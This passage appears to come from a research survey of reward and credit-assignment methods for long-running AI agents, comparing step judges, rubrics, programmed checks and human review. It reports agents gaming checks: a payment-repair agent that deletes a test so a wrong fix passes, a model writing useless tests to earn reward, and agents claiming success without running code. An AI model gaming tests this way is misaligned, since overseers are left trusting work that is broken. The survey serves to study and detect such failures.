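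A reviewer who judges each step as it happens, and can see the whole run so far, would have evidence against only about a third of these errors. Reading to the end of the run would roughly double that share. An excerpt helps only if it contains both the error and the evidence against it, as with contradictions in stories. Invented facts are sometimes easier to catch, because a reviewer can check whether the agent ever did the lookup that should have produced them.

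Someone or something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the same loop returned in a different form. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in coding agents, which recovered from opening the wrong file but rarely gave up a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug. Feedback that marks one action as bad may therefore leave the mistaken plan in place.

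Training on final results can also assign a mistake to the wrong agent. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The public labels for 21 of these 25 runs attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator. A developer who trained on such results would penalize steps that had nothing to do with the failure.

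### Judging each action by its immediate result

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for each step with the final result. A judge model scores each action +1, 0 or −1 several times, based on the action and what happened next, such as a tool's output or a change on the screen. The step's reward is the final result plus the average of these scores. If a successful run earns 1 and the scores for one step are +1, +1 and −1, that step earns 1.33.

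Agents that used tools to solve problems from a mathematics contest scored 0.25 after training with both rewards and 0.19 after training with the final result alone. For agents that operated a graphical interface, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31. The interface runs stopped after 30 steps, and the researchers tested these agents on their training tasks.

Feedback on single steps works well for properties visible in one step. In another of the paper's experiments, simulated users asked for changes visible in a single reply, such as less bold text or a friendlier tone. The model picked up a preference after an average of 10.3 conversations when it learned from both votes and hints based on the users' corrections, compared with 14.1 when it learned from votes alone. In the payment repair, however, the same kind of judge would probably approve step 40 because the edit worked, and step 60 because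 the remaining tests passed.

A judge can also be wrong about a single step. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that general-purpose step judges miss data analysis mistakes that cause no error message. In one example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometer zone around proposed roads. The code ran and saved a map, but the zone was missing from it, and the judge still marked the step correct. The judges also penalized useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the resulting error that it was wrong. When the judges selected among several attempts at a task, they did no better than a majority vote.

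Qiu and colleagues trained a judge that separates correctable mistakes from fatal ones. It can run code to inspect the files itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of the map. Using it to choose among attempts improved agents' results by about 7% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

### Scoring the finished run against a rubric

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, had a model write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each software problem. A rubric might cover which files should need changes, what kind of change to expect, and how many steps would be reasonable. A reward model then applies the rubric to the finished run and gives a score, s, from 0 to 1. The reward also depends on whether the program passes its tests:

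Tests fail: reward = (1 − γ) × s

Tests pass: reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.7, a failing run earns at most 0.3 and a passing run at least 0.7. The rubric can rank two failures or two successes, but it can't place a failure above a success.

The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. Compared with a reward based only on tests, the rubric raised the share of solved problems from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Each model solved 12 to 14 more problems. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per problem.

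This reward scores any attempt that passes the tests above any that fails them. If the shop scores the payment repair using the tests that the agent left in place, the repair passes and earns at least 0.7, however poorly it meets the rubric. An unfinished attempt that correctly identifies the double clicks earns at most 0.3. Running the original tests would expose the deleted test, but would not reveal that double clicks still cause double payments unless one of the tests covers double clicks.

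### Checking intermediate products

Some intermediate products can pass or fail a fixed check, with no need for anyone's opinion. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, wrote programs that check whether a cited passage appears in its source, whether a calculation is right, and whether code gives the recorded result when it runs again. Each check gives credit to the step that produced the item. Over a whole run:

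reward = w × final result + (1 − w) × score from the checks

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. For the first 50 updates, the weight w on the final result is 1, so only that result counts. After that, the program picks a random w between 0 and 1 for each question. When w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every check can earn more (up to 1 − w) than a right answer that passes none (w). The *SWE-TRACE* formula rules this out.

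The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Reward during training | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| no reinforcement learning | 46.8% |
| checks alone, using the dataset's list of relevant facts | 47.3% |
| final answer alone | 57.7% |
| final answer and an AI judge's scores | 58.3% |
| final answer and the programmed checks | 60.2% |
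| final answer and checks, using the dataset's list of relevant facts | 61.4% |

Rewarding the agent only for finding the relevant facts barely improved its answers, even when the list of those facts was perfect. The checks helped when the reward also depended on the final answer. On a test of math problems with images, the AI judge did slightly better than the programmed checks, which couldn't assess whether the agent had understood an image.

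Xu and colleagues note that a passed check doesn't show that the final answer is correct, and that their agents worked over short horizons. In the payment repair, checks could confirm that the agent quoted the code accurately and that the remaining tests passed, but neither check would reveal the mistake about the cause.

### Crediting notes that matter later

An agent that can't keep a whole run in context has to take notes, and a note may prove useful only much later. In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a model to write such notes. The model reads a long interaction in chunks of about ten turns and updates a stored memory after each chunk. Another model then answers questions using only what it can retrieve from the memory.

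Local questions test whether the facts from one chunk survived, while cross-chunk questions require facts from several. If an answer to a cross-chunk question contains a fact from chunk 2, the notes on chunk 2 get credit. A model could do well on both by storing everything, so the reward includes a penalty for excessive growth of the memory. Some questions also test whether the model has stored greetings and other trivia:

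score for a chunk = local score + 2 × cross-chunk score − 0.3 × growth penalty

A chunk with a local score of 0.8, a cross-chunk score of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2 gets an overall score of 1.74. Training compares this with scores for the same chunk in other attempts, so one attempt can get credit for its notes on chunk 2 and lose credit for its notes on chunk 4. In OpenAI's book project, by contrast, an early summary got no credit for improving a later one.

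The trained model averaged 55.49 across four memory systems, compared with 54.62 for Claude Opus 5 and 47.66 for the model before training. The lead over Claude was only 0.01 and 0.02 points on two of the systems, and each test used a fifth of the available questions. The improvement over the original model doesn't show that cross-chunk rewards helped, because the researchers didn't train a version without them and the model had also learned from a larger one before reinforcement learning.

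Credit also stops after five chunks, or about 50 turns, so if notes from turn 10 first cause a problem at turn 300, training can't penalize them for it. Fifty turns is much longer than a single step but far shorter than many of the interactions for which people need such a memory.

### Spreading the final result over earlier steps

*AttnSR* (2026) describes a way to credit steps without having anyone judge them. A language model's attention weights measure how much each part of its input influences the processing of later parts. The method follows these weights backward from the final step to find the earlier steps most closely connected with it. Those steps get extra reward if the run did better than a running average, and a penalty if it did worse.

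On 274 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the method raised success from 91.2% to 97.1%, reducing failures from 24 to 8. In a simulated science laboratory, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%. In an online shopping test, success rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, but a score that gives partial credit fell from 70.7 to 69.7.

Attention doesn't show whether an earlier step was good or bad. If the payment repair passes its tests, the method could reward the mistaken plan at step 12 because many later steps depended on it.

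The table compares these additions with training on the final result alone:

| Source and task | Added reward | Final result alone | With the addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, *OpenClaw-RL*: mathematics with tools | votes on each action | 19% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, *OpenClaw-RL*: graphical interface | votes on each action | 31% | 33% |
| Han and colleagues: software, larger model | rubric for the finished run | 61.1% | 63.5% |
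| Xu and colleagues: HotpotQA, smaller model | programmed checks | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| *AttnSR*: household tasks | final result spread over steps | 91.2% | 97.1% |

The tasks and models differ too much to tell from the gains which addition is best. All the tests measure success only at the end, so they can't show whether the agents drifted less.

### Scores that rise as a run gets longer

A developer can save time and money by scoring a run before it ends. Yao and colleagues developed a method that compares several unfinished attempts at the same software problem. A judge scores each attempt against criteria such as whether the agent reproduced the bug or checked its edit.

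When the judge chose among eight attempts by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra after 60 steps, 67.6% of the chosen runs succeeded. Choosing at random would have given 58.6%, and the best method for choosing among complete runs reached 63.4%. Partial runs therefore contain useful information about the outcome, partly because agents rarely abandon a wrong first idea.

The scores were much less useful for following one run over time. The researchers took one run for each of 500 problems and scored it every ten steps without comparing it with other runs. At step 10 the average score was 0.431. By step 100 it had nearly doubled, to 0.852, although the judge was scoring the same runs with the same outcomes. About 59% of this model's runs succeed, so if the scores are read as chances of success, they were too low early on and far too high later.

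The predictions also got worse between step 10 and step 100. The logarithmic penalty used to fit reward models rose from 0.755 to 3.514, while always predicting 50% would give 0.693. This is equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a probability of 47% at step 10 and 3% at step 100. This is probably because a longer run contains more visible work, such as edits and tests, and so appears to meet more of the criteria whether or not the work is correct.

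This length bias does little harm when a developer compares runs at the same step. But a developer who rewarded each rise in the score would give an agent about 0.42 points just for continuing from step 10 to step 100. Subtracting the last forecast from the final result would correct the total, but the penalty would be misplaced, as with the chapter forecasts, because the last step of a failed run would lose about 0.85 points.

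Yao and colleagues also used scores for the first 40 steps to train a 9-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on complete runs rose from 44.5% to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% after training on the test results of complete runs. The scores ranked two runs in the same order as the test results only 60.9% of the time, so training evidently can work without a close match between them.

This result is encouraging for feedback on partial runs, but the feedback drew on information from complete runs. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria for each problem after comparing earlier runs that passed with runs that failed. The 1.9-point lead over ordinary training is also small, and the reported margins of error don't include chance differences between training runs.

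The first 40 steps included some evidence about the repair itself, since agents typically made their first edit at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28. On one of the three data splits, models trained on the first 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps succeeded 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of the time, respectively. The files an agent had opened only weakly predicted its success, even when the researchers knew which files needed changes.

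### What rewarding only the end encourages

A reward for passing tests is the same for a direct repair as for one with a hundred wasted steps. Han and colleagues argue that this allows runs to grow longer. Yao and colleagues observed that complete runs became longer when training used test results and shorter when it used scores for the first 40 steps.

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, 34.3% of the groups of attempts could not be used for training on test results because all attempts in the group had the same result. With scores for partial runs, the judge set aside only 9.9% of groups as too similar to compare.

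A more serious problem is that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. According to *The Horizon Gap*, a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or solutions that had leaked into the training data. A reviewer who double-clicked the shop's payment button would reject the agent's repair, even though it passes every remaining test. Training on those tests would still reward the whole run, including the steps that removed useful code and deleted a test.

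A model can also learn to pursue the reward instead of the task. In the MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write useless tests that its program could easily pass. Scoring individual steps makes this harder only if the scores measure something the agent can't fake. Yao and colleagues looked for two simple forms of exploitation in the first 40 steps. Their method didn't increase the share of runs that ended early, and agents claimed success without running any program in only 0.4% to 0.6% of runs. Those figures come from a text search, which could have missed subtler cases.

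As in the experiments with long texts, the scores used for training and evaluation may miss the same flaws. *The Horizon Gap* also notes this risk for agents. If a rubric rewards agents for running tests, and the evaluation also counts test runs, an agent can improve on both by running tests unrelated to the bug.

### What human reviewers need to see

The amount of a run that a person has to read depends on the question:

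| Question | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- |
| Was the agent allowed to do this? | the action and a list of permitted actions |
| Is this quotation or calculation correct? | the step and its source |
| Did the code do what the agent reports? | the step and the resulting file |
| Is the agent stuck in a loop? | a series of steps |
| Does the plan fit what the agent has found? | the plan and all the observations so far |
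| Is the agent still working on the request? | the original request and the course of the run |
| Has the agent left unwanted changes behind? | a full list of outside changes and the final state |

Questions about permission need an answer before the agent acts. A list of permitted actions could have stopped the agent in the simulated company from renaming its account, and a limit on waiting could have ended the run long before its 81st idle turn. A low score afterward wouldn't restore the account name, though it might improve the next version of the agent.

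For each of the 95 failed runs, the annotations by Wang, Wen and colleagues also estimate which safeguards could have reached the error:

| Safeguard | Runs in which it could have reached the error |
| --- | --- |
| independent judge who reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 |
| checking beliefs against the actual files or websites | 41 |
| human review | 31 |
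| tests | 20 |

These are Claude's judgments from reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

A summary based on the agents' own messages would miss much of the evidence that an independent judge needs. In 41 of the 95 runs, the agents never mentioned contradicting evidence that was in their input. A summary of the payment repair might read "checked the logs and removed the code that repeated payments", which is true but leaves out the double clicks.

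When a run becomes too long for the model, Han and colleagues avoid some of this loss by keeping the exact text of important steps, with their step numbers, because rewording can change a file name or an error message. But their reward model helps select the important steps, and it could drop the log from step 9 if nothing had yet shown why the log mattered.

More context doesn't improve every judgment. When Fei and colleagues had a model extract facts from a chunk, its facts were vaguer when it had the full history than when it had only the facts from the two preceding chunks. With the shorter context, it included 25% more proper nouns and 59% more numbers per fact. A reviewer who checks details may therefore work better with a short passage, while a second reviewer could compare the plan with the whole run.

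People rarely have time to read hundreds of steps. A model could search the full record for observations that conflict with the agent's plan and show a person each one alongside the plan, as in a debate over quoted text. For the payment repair, the person would need to read only the log entry from step 9, the plan from step 12 and the shop's original request.
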